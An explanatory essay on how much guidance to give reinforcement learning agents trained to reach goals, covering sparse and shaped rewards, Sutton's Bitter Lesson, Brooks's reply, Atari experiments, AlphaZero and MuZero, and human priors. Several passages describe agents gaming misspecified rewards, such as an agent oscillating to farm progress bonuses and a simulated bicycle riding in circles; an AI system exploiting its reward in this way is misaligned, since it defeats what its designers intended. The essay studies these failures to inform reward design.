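# How much structure to specify when training reinforcement learning agents to reach goals

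## What it means to specify a task by its goal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Engineers use it to train robots, game-playing programs and language models. Whoever sets up the training has to specify what counts as success, and can also give the agent some guidance on how to succeed, such as a map, a few worked examples or extra reward for getting closer. Researchers have long disagreed about how much guidance to give. Good guidance greatly reduces the practice the agent needs, but it takes effort to provide, and bad guidance can teach the agent the wrong thing.

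In *What Supervision Scales?*, Florensa (2020) explains that a reward lets people state "what" they want from a complex system without knowing "how" the system should do it. The simplest reward is 1 when the agent completes the task and 0 otherwise, and a person with no knowledge of the machine can write it down. But Florensa also reports that most learning algorithms struggle with so little information.

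Most of what follows uses the example of a robot that has to reach its charging dock in a building where it has never been.

### States, actions and rewards

The usual mathematical model of such a problem is the Markov decision process. At each time step the robot is in some state, which might consist of its position, heading and battery level. It takes an action, such as rolling forward one metre, and moves to a new state that depends only on the old state and the action, perhaps with some randomness. Each step also brings a reward, a single number. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a starting state to some cut-off.

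Training aims at the policy with the highest expected return, which is the sum of all rewards with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. A reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its value when γ = 0.99 and about 0.6% when γ = 0.95.

*From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) distinguishes the environment from the task. The environment consists of the states, the actions and the laws that lead from one state to the next. The task is a goal, expressed as a reward. A robot in one building can therefore be given any number of tasks, such as finding the dock or finding the lift. A goal-conditioned policy takes the desired goal as an input, so a single policy can pursue either one.

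### The goal reward

In a goal-defined task, the agent succeeds if it reaches a specified end state or produces a checkable outcome, whatever route it takes. The matching reward is 1 in the goal state and 0 everywhere else. This reward is called sparse because the agent gets it only at the goal. A dense reward comes at many steps, usually for apparent progress.

The goal reward favours reaching the goal soon and staying there, although the designer mentioned neither. If the robot arrives at step T and stays, it collects γᵀ + γᵀ⁺¹ + γᵀ⁺² and so on, which adds up to γᵀ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ) puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1 and leaves γᵀ. At γ = 0.99, a robot that docks after 100 steps and stays scores 0.37, and one that takes 200 steps scores 0.13. A robot that docks after 100 steps but rolls off ten steps later scores only 0.035.

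*A Single Goal is All You Need* (Liu, Tang and Eysenbach, 2024) defines its objective as the discounted share of time that a policy spends in the goal state. It rightly treats γ as part of the problem description, because changing γ can change which policy is best. Suppose a robot can reach its dock by a shortcut that takes 50 steps but leaves it permanently stuck one time in five, or by a safe route that takes 100 steps. The shortcut scores higher at γ = 0.99 (0.48 against 0.37), but the safe route scores higher at γ = 0.999 (0.90 against 0.76). By choosing γ, the designer decides, perhaps without noticing, how much risk the robot should take to save time.

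Another common convention gives the agent a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches the goal, and then ends the episode. *DISCOVER* (2025), a method for training on sparse rewards, uses this form, and *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) places it in the older family of shortest-path problems, where each action carries a penalty. *GCHR* (2025) assumes that a goal, once achieved, stays achieved, which is true of a dock that latches onto the robot. Under this assumption, maximising value amounts to maximising the discounted probability of reaching the goal.

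Reaching a target and staying there are different goals, and a designer has to know which one is wanted. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues, 2026) trained simulated robots to reach targets and measured both their success rate, the share of episodes in which the robot touched the target region at least once, and the number of steps out of 1,000 that it spent inside. A humanoid that learned only to arrive as early as possible had a success rate of 100% but spent almost no time at the target, because it lunged at full speed and fell over. A robot arm with the same kind of objective got a cube to its target in about 90% of episodes, but hit the cube so hard that it slid past. The paper then changed the objective so that arrival counted only if the robot matched the goal for a run of consecutive steps (32 for the humanoid, 20 for the arm). The new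 objective added nothing about gait or balance, but the humanoid now slowed down on its approach and spent nearly 600 of the 1,000 steps at the target.

People are not especially good at specifying a task by its goal. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) showed 15 people short videos of robots and asked them to write an objective that would produce the same behaviour, once as a goal (a list of facts to achieve) and once as a reward (a table of scores). Of the goals, 18% were correct, against 47% of the rewards. The usual mistake was to include an intermediate step in the goal, for example that the robot is holding the suitcase, when it had put the suitcase down by the end of the video. In a rerun with five people and clearer videos, 73% of the goals and 67% of the rewards were correct, so much of the first gap was probably due to the presentation. I would not rely on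 any of the percentages with samples this small, but the mistake is still informative because it shows people describing a procedure when asked for an end state.

Rani and colleagues also call a correct objective underspecified if other behaviour would satisfy it equally well, and overspecified if a shorter statement would specify the same behaviour. Both definitions assume that the designer has one particular behaviour in mind. A designer who does not care which corridor the robot takes to the dock has no reason to mind that the objective allows many routes.

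### The robot meets a blocked corridor

In this example, the robot moves one metre per step, and a straight corridor runs 40 metres from its starting point to the dock. Ten metres along, a side passage offers a longer route, which is 40 metres from that junction to the dock. Stacked furniture blocks the main corridor 10 metres short of the dock, and the robot has just driven up to it.

If the designer specifies the task as a written route ("forward 40 metres, then stop"), the robot is stuck. The instruction doesn't mention a dock, so the robot has no basis for trying another way. But the route needs no training, and anyone who reads it knows in advance where the robot will go.

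Suppose instead that the designer pays the robot 1 for each metre by which its straight-line distance to the dock shrinks, and charges 1 for each metre by which it grows. At the furniture the robot has earned 30. To earn the last 10 it must first back up 20 metres, at a cost of 20, and then win back 30 on the long way round. Without discounting, the detour comes out 10 ahead. With discounting, the losses come early and the gains late. If the robot closes the distance evenly on the way round, the detour is worth about +2 at γ = 0.99 and about −8 at γ = 0.95. In the latter case the best policy from where the robot stands is to stay beside the furniture for ever. Even in the former, a robot that is still learning has to put up with 20 losing steps before it sees any benefit. (Reward shaping is the practice of adding extra rewards to a task to speed up learning, and there is a theorem that gives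 a form of progress payment which leaves the best policy unchanged.)

If the agent is rewarded only at the dock, standing still scores 0. The detour takes 60 steps from the furniture, so it scores 0.55 at γ = 0.99 and 0.05 at γ = 0.95. It scores higher than standing still at any discount factor above 0.

That describes the best policy, though, and the robot still has to learn it. A robot that practised only with the corridor open may drive into the furniture, just like the route-follower. During practice, an attempt that ends one metre from the dock earns the same reward as one that ends in a broom cupboard. Learning therefore depends on exploration, trying actions whose results are unknown in order to find better ones. Liu and colleagues used contrastive learning to train simulated robots to reach single distant goals without any reward signal, and *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent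 Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) investigates why this works.

Florensa proposes to judge any form of supervision by how much knowledge of the domain it takes to provide, how much practice the agent then needs, and how fast these requirements grow with each new task. The written route takes a lot of knowledge and no practice, and somebody has to rewrite it for every building. The bare goal takes little knowledge to provide and little work to change for a new building, but the agent needs a lot of practice. The progress reward is somewhere between them, since straight-line distance is easy to compute but a poor guide in a building full of corners.

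### Where a designer can add structure

Human-supplied structure is anything a designer adds beyond the goal to steer learning or behaviour. Mohan, Zhang and Lindauer (2023), in *Structure in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call the knowledge behind it "side information", meaning knowledge that isn't needed to state the decision problem but may help solve it. This knowledge can come from science, everyday understanding or a practitioner's experience, and designers can build it into the reward or elsewhere.

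| Where structure enters | For the dock robot | What the designer must know |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | A payment for each metre of progress | A measure of progress that can be trusted |
| Subgoals and curricula | A bonus at the side passage; early practice close to the dock | Which waypoints lie on a good route, or which versions of the task are easier |
| Demonstrations | Recordings of a person steering the robot to the dock | How to do the task, at least passably |
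| Set of actions | "Go to the next doorway" in place of motor commands | Which movements the task will never need |
| Inputs | Distances to the walls in place of raw images | Which information matters |
| Network | A built-in memory for places already visited | What kind of pattern the solution has |
| Planner | A search for the shortest path on a map | How actions change the world |
| Limits on conduct | A top speed near people | Which behaviour is unacceptable, and how to detect it |
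| Training environment | Simulated buildings with randomly blocked corridors | What the robot will meet in use |

Some of these are routine. Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2022) note that many practical tasks with goal states rely on rewards for reaching subgoals. The entries also differ in how long they last. A curriculum ends with training, whereas a planner or a speed limit stays in use after the robot is deployed, along with any mistakes in it.

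The designer no longer has to write all this by hand. *Weights or Skills?* (2026), a survey of robot learning, describes systems in which a language model writes the reward as computer code. One of them, Eureka, revises its code using statistics from each round of training, and its rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks. In other systems, the language model writes a series of increasingly difficult training environments. These methods greatly reduce the work of specifying structure, but the agent still depends on that structure, and a wrong reward will mislead it whether a person or a language model wrote it.

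### Why there is always some structure

Training an agent to reach a goal always involves specifying more than the goal. Even in the simplest version of the dock task, someone has to choose the robot's sensors, build or pick the simulator, decide how close to the dock is close enough, and set the length of an episode. If an episode lasts only 30 steps, the robot cannot cover the 40 metres, so every policy scores zero and there is nothing to learn from. Liu and colleagues trained their agents without rewards, demonstrations or subgoals, but they still supplied an observation of the goal and counted an episode as a success if the agent came sufficiently close at least once.

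Such choices can matter more than the reward. In *Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL*, Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024) took three simulated robots from a popular benchmark, undid one of the designers' choices at a time, retrained, and tested each resulting policy in an environment without any of those choices. The humanoid scored 7,554 with every choice in place and 5,237 with a sparse reward. With the dense reward restored, it scored 0 when the agent observed the simulator's entire raw state instead of a selection of useful quantities, 67 when its actions were raw motor torques, and 705 when episodes no longer ended as soon as the humanoid fell.

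The results differed for the other two robots. A robotic hand's performance fell from 38,777 to 0 with a sparse reward, and also to 0 when every episode began from the same state, but it rose to 141,155 when the hand trained on a single goal instead of the designers' range of goals. For a four-legged robot, ending episodes early made hardly any difference. Three robots are too few to support general rules about which choice matters most, but they show that "we used only a sparse reward" leaves out much of what an agent was given. *A General Approach of Automated Environment Design* (2025) lists earlier studies in robotics and computer games that support this, including work on how often the agent can act.

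A designer also can't always settle the choices one by one. Park and colleagues used Eureka, running on GPT-4, to design parts of the four-legged robot's training. It matched the human design when it wrote only the reward or only the inputs (0.99 and 0.97, against 0.97 for the human design), but when it wrote both, the score fell to 0.20. Language models have improved a lot since then, so the low score is best read as a sign of how much the reward and the inputs depend on each other.

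There are three broad positions on how much structure to add and of what kind. The first is to give the agent only the goal and let it work out the rest, which takes more practice. The second is to build in part of the solution wherever people already know something reliable that the agent would otherwise have to discover. The third is to state the goal and add limits on conduct, for instance through constrained training, where the agent maximises its reward while keeping some measured harm below a cap. The robot could then take any corridor to the dock as long as it does not run anyone over.

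## The case for giving the agent only a goal

In the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto advise designers to reward an agent only for reaching its goal. The reward should communicate what the agent should achieve, not how to achieve it. For example, a chess program should earn reward for winning and nothing for taking pieces or controlling the centre of the board, because a program rewarded for taking pieces might find a way to take them and still lose the game.

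Suppose, for example, that a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and the designer adds 0.25 for each captured piece. A program that wins after capturing two pieces scores 1.5, while one that captures twelve and then loses scores 2, so training favours the losing program.

The advice leaves room for human knowledge. Sutton and Barto object to putting such knowledge in the reward, but suggest putting it in the agent's starting policy or its initial value function, which estimates the return the agent can expect from each state. A designer could follow their advice and still use demonstrations to give the dock robot a reasonable starting policy. Sutton and Barto also suggest that a can-collecting robot might lose reward for bumping into things, which would limit how it behaves.

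The reward also has to cover everything the designer wants. In one of Sutton and Barto's exercises, a robot gets a reward of 1 for escaping from a maze and 0 at all other times, with no discounting, and it shows no improvement. Escaping after 20,000 steps earns the same total reward as escaping after 20, so the reward doesn't encourage the robot to escape faster.

### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, went much further and argued against building human knowledge of a problem into any part of an AI system. His argument has four premises, which he draws from the history of the field:

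1. Again and again, researchers have given AI systems knowledge that people already had.
2. Doing so always improves results at first, and researchers enjoy it.
3. In the long run it stops helping, and even holds back further progress.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which puts more and more computation into search and learning.

Sutton concludes that people should build in only general methods for discovering things, and leave the discoveries to the agent. He doesn't discuss rewards in the essay, but the argument applies to them, since a shaped reward or a list of subgoals builds in what the designer knows about the solution.

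Sutton attributes the pattern to computation getting exponentially cheaper. The amount available hardly changes during a single research project, so adding human knowledge looks like the only way to get better results. Over a slightly longer period, far more computation becomes available, and the methods that can use it perform better. Sutton accepts that adding human knowledge and using more computation need not conflict in principle, but in practice they compete for researchers' time. He also thinks that methods with a lot of human knowledge built in tend to be complicated in ways that make general methods harder to apply.

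His evidence comes from the history of four fields. In chess, a program based on massive search beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, with programs that combined search with learning from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed methods that looked for edges and simple shapes.

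These histories are less clear-cut than Sutton makes them. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) explains that Deep Blue, the 1997 chess program, had much the same design as later chess engines, which combined search with features that grandmasters had crafted for judging positions. The winning program therefore used human knowledge too. Sutton notes that modern vision networks keep convolution, a design that applies the same pattern detector everywhere in an image, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that human ingenuity had moved into the network's design. Sutton also picked his cases as prominent examples of the lesson, and did not count cases where built-in knowledge lasted. His cases do support a weaker claim, that methods able to use more computation tend to overtake methods that can't.

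### Four reasons to leave the knowledge out

People who hold this position rely on at least four separate arguments, and a reader could accept some of them without the others.

One reason to give the agent only a goal is that the designer may not know the best solution. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that if a human expert judges each action before anyone has seen its consequences, the agent can't discover strategies that the expert underrates. This matters most where good solutions look wrong to experts, and very little if the designer has an accurate map and wants a robot to take the shortest path.

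The argument from computation applies even to advice that is useful today. As more computation allows more practice, built-in knowledge that helped the agent early on comes to limit how well it can perform. The dock robot rewarded for straight-line progress is a small example, since at γ = 0.95 extra practice would only have made it better at staying beside the stacked furniture. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022), a research programme that Sutton helped to write, gives low priority to human input and domain knowledge because methods that rely on them typically do not scale with computation.

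But cheaper computation allows more practice only if the agent can practise in a simulator. A physical robot still takes as long as before to roll down a corridor. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that real-world experience takes time, and count this as a possible safety benefit because it may slow down AI systems that improve themselves. The ceiling argument is therefore much weaker for robots without a good simulator.

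Providing an agent with domain knowledge also takes effort, which designers have to repeat in each new domain. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2019) points out that much of this effort is hidden. A researcher who reuses settings from earlier work on the same games may not know how much work went into finding them. The argument is strongest for people who want one agent for many domains, and weakest for a firm with a single warehouse. It has also become weaker now that language models can write rewards and training environments, as Eureka does.

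The last argument is that built-in knowledge hides how good the learning algorithm is. If an agent does well with a hand-made reward and carefully chosen inputs, its designers may have solved the hard part of the problem themselves. Hessel and colleagues note that if the agent then fails in a new domain, it can be unclear whether the built-in assumptions were wrong or the algorithm lacks something important. Sutton similarly ends his essay by arguing that building in what we have discovered makes it harder to see how an agent could make its own discoveries. This is a good reason for researchers to leave knowledge out of an experiment, but it doesn't matter to someone who just needs a robot to find its dock.

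### Replacing hand-made parts on Atari games

Hessel and colleagues tested some of these claims on agents that learn to play Atari video games. Such agents usually have several parts that people have tuned for those games. The researchers replaced four of these parts with adaptive ones, which adjust themselves during training, and measured the effect on 57 games.

| Part | Hand-made version | Adaptive version | Which did better on Atari |
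|---|---|---|---|
| Size of rewards | Clip every reward to between −1 and 1 | Rescale using a running average and spread of returns | Hand-made, by a significant margin |
| Discount factor | One tuned value for all games | Adjust the value during training | Adaptive, slightly |
| Repeated actions | Repeat each action 4 times | Let the agent choose how long to repeat, up to 6 times | Hand-made, slightly |
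| Image processing | Shrink the images, remove the colour and stack four together | Feed full-size colour images to a network with a memory | Adaptive |

Each comparison started from an agent with all four adaptive parts and replaced one with its hand-made version. The researchers trained a separate agent on each game, averaged eight runs, and took the median score across games relative to human players.

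Reward clipping is a crude use of human knowledge, but it can work well. With clipping, a 10-point prize and a 500-point prize both count as 1, so the agent learns to collect as many prizes as it can, whatever they are worth. This is the wrong objective, but pursuing it is evidently a very good way to score highly on many Atari games, though not all. In *Centipede*, for example, the agent with clipped rewards got stuck with a poor policy, and the adaptive version scored significantly higher.

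Liu and colleagues treat the discount factor, γ, as part of the problem. On Atari, however, the final score involves no discounting, so a γ below 1 is only an aid to learning. The adaptive agent adjusted γ in whichever direction improved its undiscounted returns. This lengthened its horizon, 1/(1 − γ), to around 1,000 steps or more in some games and shortened it in others. In a toy problem with nine states in a row, fixed values of γ between 0.5 and 0.9 worked best. An adaptive agent that started at 0.95, which did poorly as a fixed value, learned to lower γ and did as well as the best fixed setting.

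Hessel and colleagues also tried removing some parts without replacing them. An agent that maximised the undiscounted score directly did very poorly overall, although it beat some of the best agents of the time on the bowling game. An agent that learned from the raw rewards, with no clipping or rescaling, also did very poorly. An agent that chose a new action at every frame kept up for the first 100 million frames and then levelled off. Of the agents in the experiment, these three came closest to being given only the goal. The results therefore support letting the agent learn structure that people used to supply, rather than removing that structure altogether.

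Reward clipping also illustrates the argument about hidden weaknesses. While everyone clipped rewards, it was easy to overlook how badly the underlying algorithm handled rewards of different sizes. Hessel and colleagues recommend dropping the hand-made parts from future Atari research, partly because those parts might hide such problems.

The second half of the experiment tested whether the parts would transfer to a different kind of task. The researchers trained two agents, one with all the adaptive parts and one with all the hand-made parts, on 28 simulated control tasks, where the inputs are physical measurements instead of images and the actions are continuous. They changed only what the new inputs and outputs required, and tuned nothing. The adaptive agent did much better on average and was rarely worse on any single task. It also had a higher average than an agent other researchers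 had tuned for these tasks, though the tuned agent did better on a few.

This is good evidence that settings tuned for one domain can be a poor fit for another. It doesn't show which setting hurt performance, since the researchers compared only whole agents on the control tasks. It also doesn't show that clipping transfers badly, because all the rewards in these tasks already lay between 0 and 1, so clipping left them unchanged.

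### From AlphaGo to MuZero

Supporters of this position most often cite a series of game-playing programs from DeepMind. AlphaGo, from 2016, learned to play Go partly from databases of human games. It also used hand-made input features and the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change how good the position is for a player. AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, learned without human games. Its successor, AlphaZero, also dropped the use of rotations and reflections, and it learned chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) as well as Go.

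AlphaZero has a neural network that takes in a board position and produces two things: a probability p for each move, and a value v, its estimate of how the game will end. Before each move, a tree search plays out many possible continuations (800 during training). It favours moves that the network rates highly and moves that it has rarely tried. The search produces a new set of move probabilities, π, which are usually better than the network's own. AlphaZero plays both sides of the game in this way until it ends with an outcome z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

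l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

Reducing the first term brings the predicted outcome closer to the game's actual result, which is the only reward. Reducing the second brings the network's move probabilities closer to those from the search, and the third term keeps the weights small. A better network improves the search, which in turn gives the network better probabilities to learn from.

Silver and colleagues used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games, 44 million of them in nine hours for chess alone. AlphaZero overtook the leading chess program, Stockfish, after four hours of training. In a 100-game match, it beat Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws. It also beat the shogi program Elmo by 90 games to 8, with 2 draws, and a version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 to 40. In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second, against Stockfish's 70 million, so what it had learned made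 up for searching far fewer positions. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, credits AlphaZero with first showing that one method could be both general and strong.

This supports the arguments from cost and from the designer's ignorance. The same algorithm, with almost the same settings, reached superhuman strength in three games without strategic advice from anyone. It rediscovered the most common human chess openings, and Silver and Sutton report that it also found fundamentally new strategies that changed how people play.

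The Go result is weaker evidence that removing human knowledge makes a program stronger. AlphaZero's opponent was a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days, far less than the full version. Silver and colleagues also thought it likely that some standard chess techniques, such as opening books and tables of solved endgames, could have improved AlphaZero further. They left these out to study self-play learning on its own. In one side experiment, they replaced AlphaZero's board-shaped encoding of moves with a plain list. AlphaZero ended up almost exactly as strong but trained slightly more slowly, which fits Sutton's claim that built-in structure helps mainly in the short term.

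Board games are also unusually well suited to training an agent that has only a goal. Every game ends in a result, and an agent that plays against itself always has an opponent of its own strength, so it keeps both winning and losing. A dock robot that starts with random movements may never reach the dock, which would leave it with no successes to learn from.

Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, objected to describing these programs as blank slates. He distinguished what a system has from the outset (its algorithms, representations and knowledge) from what it learns by experience. *Note Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a reader's summary of the paper, records that the tree search belongs to the first group. DeepMind's researchers built it in, rather than having the programs learn it from self-play.

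Silver and colleagues list what else they built into AlphaZero. They gave it the complete rules, which it used to work out the position after each imagined move and to recognise the end of a game. Its inputs and outputs matched the layout of the board. They also used the typical number of legal moves to set how much it explored, and cut off games that ran too long.

Marcus was right that AlphaZero was not a blank slate. Its tree search does little to weaken Sutton's argument, since search is one of the two methods he wants people to build in. The rules are a more serious problem because they gave AlphaZero a perfect simulator of its world. The dock robot has no such simulator, so it can't work out from known rules what will happen when it pushes against a particular door.

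DeepMind's reply, in effect, was MuZero, published in 2019. MuZero also uses tree search, but with a model learned from experience. The model predicts only what the search uses (the reward, the value of the position and the likely good moves) rather than reproducing the whole board. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go, and set a new record on the 57 Atari games. It largely answers the objection about the rules, although it still got the legal moves in the current position from the real game. It doesn't answer the objection about search, because people still designed the search.

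### The position since 2025

Silver, who led much of the work on these programs, and Sutton now want to extend the approach beyond games to the real world. They propose agents that keep learning from long streams of experience, with "grounded" rewards based on an action's consequences instead of an expert's opinion of it. A health assistant's reward might depend on the user's resting heart rate and sleep. Human reports can also count when they describe consequences, such as a person's opinion of a cake they have eaten rather than an expert's guess from the recipe.

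The proposal includes more structure than "only a goal" suggests. A user would state an aim such as getting fitter, and a neural network would turn it into a reward by selecting and combining signals such as heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user's satisfaction would help to correct that reward over time. Steps taken is a measure of progress, much like the dock robot's reward per metre, so the proposal still uses some shaping, though a network chooses it instead of a person. Silver and Sutton argue that this approach would let people correct a bad reward before it did great harm, but they say there is no guarantee of perfect alignment. They also expect agents that act alone for long periods to leave people fewer chances to intervene.

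Their main example of the new approach also began with human knowledge. AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, started from about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning. That fits a moderate version of the position, in which the agent starts from human examples and improves through experience. Sutton said in a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, that nothing is wrong with prior knowledge, and that it conflicts with learning in practice because people attached to existing knowledge play down learning.

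Sutton's own design for such an agent is OaK, short for "options and knowledge". An option is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop, such as "go to the next doorway". In *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a talk at the NeurIPS conference, he describes a cycle of five steps, which for the dock robot might go as follows:

1. The robot constructs a feature, a pattern in its observations such as being in a doorway.
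2. It sets itself the subtask of bringing that feature about.
3. It learns an option that solves the subtask.
4. It learns a model of the option, which predicts where the robot will end up and what reward it will collect on the way.
5. It plans with these models, doorway by doorway instead of metre by metre.

The robot ends up with subgoals and a planner, two forms of structure that designers often supply. Sutton objects to people choosing the subgoals, because they can't anticipate all the ones an agent will need. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports that, in a lecture at MIT, he compared an agent creating its own subgoals to a baby who moves from toy to toy and invents a new problem with each one.

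OaK remains largely a plan. Sutton said in the lecture that he could not yet show large-scale examples, mainly because OaK needs neural networks that learn continually without losing what they know or their ability to learn more, and nobody has made that reliable. In the Sequoia interview he said that no agent has learned a model and then planned with it, but MuZero has done this, using a model that predicts one move at a time. Khurram Javed, his former student, immediately put the claim more accurately, saying that no agent has done it with abstractions it discovered for itself.

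Both men have since made the idea central to a company. Sutton left Keen Technologies in July 2026 to found Oak Lab with Javed (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). The lab eventually wants to run a trillion-parameter agent on 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain, with both learning and planning happening in real time (The Decoder, *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*). Javed says this is impossible with current hardware but hopes for it in five to ten years.

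Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is much better funded. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* that it raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation and is committed to reaching superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe a "superlearner" that would learn without pre-training or imitation. Such a system would be a purer test of the position than AlphaProof, but Huang and Lin work for one of the company's investors and are describing an ambition. Founding a company is not evidence that the view behind it is correct. Neither is raising a billion dollars, because investors can reasonably back an idea that will probably fail if the payoff would be large enough.

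## The case for building in part of the solution

An agent given only a goal needs more practice to make up for the missing guidance, and practice outside a simulator is slow. A dock robot that takes a minute per attempt would need about 84 years to match the 44 million games of chess that AlphaZero played in nine hours. The main argument for building in part of the solution is therefore sample efficiency, meaning how little experience an agent needs to reach a given level of performance.

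Supporters of this position also point out that some knowledge is certain. The robot can't drive through walls, a door connects the rooms on either side of it, and the owner of the building probably has a floor plan. If the robot has to discover all this by bumping into things, it learns only what its designer could have told it. Designers only need to supply what they reliably know and can leave the rest, including their hunches, to learning.

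People don't start from nothing either. In The Gradient's *How to fix reinforcement learning* (2018), Andrey Kurenkov gives the example of learning a new board game. A person reads the rules, or guesses them from other games, and never has to work out the aim from a long series of wins and losses. Kurenkov wants agents to have similar help. One of his suggestions is a goal-conditioned policy, which people who favor specifying only the goal would also accept. He also thinks agents can start with knowledge from earlier tasks, without hand-written rules.

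### Brooks on where the human effort goes

A week after Sutton published *The Bitter Lesson*, Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that people had shifted their ingenuity to the training data as well as the network's design.

Brooks's main example is image labelling. A network without convolution would have to learn from data that an object can appear anywhere in a picture, and he expects that training it would take many orders of magnitude more resources.

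The same networks lack colour constancy, the ability to recognise an object's colour under different lighting. Brooks blames this for an error in which a network for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed-limit sign. People don't make this mistake, because they know that stop signs are red and speed-limit signs are white. A much larger set of training images might fix the problem, but people would have to collect and label them. In Brooks's view, that work builds in just as much knowledge as designing a colour-constancy stage would.

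I think that goes too far. A label gives the right answer for one image and leaves the network to find a method, while a colour-constancy stage specifies part of the method. But both take human work, and Brooks is right that a comparison should count all of it.

He proposes to judge a method by all the resources it uses, including computation and energy. In 2019 he estimated that the computers in a self-driving car use about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain, and he expected slower progress in chips to make heavy computation impractical. Companies have since trained far larger networks, so his forecast looks wrong for anyone who can afford the hardware, though it has been more accurate for small robots, which have to carry their own batteries.

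### What people bring to a new video game

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people rely on what they already know. They built a browser game in which the player must fetch a key and then reach a door while avoiding spikes and an enemy. They then made versions that each removed some of the player's usual clues but kept the same underlying structure, reward and shortest route. For each version, they recruited 120 people online and asked them to finish as quickly as possible, without telling them the goal. Nobody played more than once.

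| Change to the game | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Game states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Normal-looking ladders that need an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Plain blocks in place of recognisable objects | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space that looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies and fire for ladders | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
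| Misleading empty space, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Plain blocks, with decoy blocks everywhere else | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| No visual clues of any of these kinds | 20 | 40 | About 9 times the original |

Recognising a key as a key helps. Nearly everyone reached the key before the door in the original game, but only 42 of the 120 players did so when both were plain blocks. Players depended even more on two very general assumptions: that things which stand out from the background are worth visiting, and that things which look alike behave alike. In the version without any visual clues, many people gave up and the researchers had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25, so the 20-minute average probably understates how hard that version was.

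The full game was too hard for the learning agents of the time, so Dubey and colleagues used a smaller one to compare people with a machine. Forty people finished it in just under a minute, using about 3,000 actions. Another forty played the same game with meaningless textures and took two minutes and 6,500 actions. An agent with a built-in reward for curiosity needed about 4 million actions for either version.

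These results show that prior knowledge speeds up learning, but the missing clues explain only a small part of the gap between people and the agent. Even with meaningless textures, the agent needed about 600 times as many actions as people did. People still knew that things fall, that the left arrow key moves a character left and that games have goals. They may also be better at learning from a few attempts.

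The agent also had some human knowledge built in. Hiding most of the clues did not significantly affect its performance, but it needed nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked alike. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to its convolutional network, whose built-in assumption of visual similarity is the kind of human contribution Brooks had in mind.

The experiment doesn't show how an agent should get such knowledge. Infants begin to perceive separate objects at about two months and to group them by similarity at three to five months, but they recognise particular objects quickly only at 18 to 24 months. Dubey and colleagues suggest that if people learn much of what they know about objects, agents might learn it too instead of having it built in. Sutton could accept their findings and still object to writing the knowledge in by hand.

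### Paying for progress without creating a loop

Designers often know roughly which way the goal lies, and the obvious way to use this knowledge is to pay the agent for getting closer. Suppose an agent is 10 steps from a goal worth 10, with γ = 0.99. The designer adds a bonus of 1 for each step nearer and charges nothing for a step away. If the agent walks straight to the goal, it collects ten bonuses and the goal reward:

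(1 + γ + γ² + … + γ⁹) + 10γ⁹ ≈ 9.6 + 9.1 = 18.7

If it steps forward and back for ever, it collects a bonus on every second step:

1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²) ≈ 50

The designer wanted the agent to reach the goal, but the agent now does best by never arriving.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. Klassen (2016) quotes their account in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on reward shaping.

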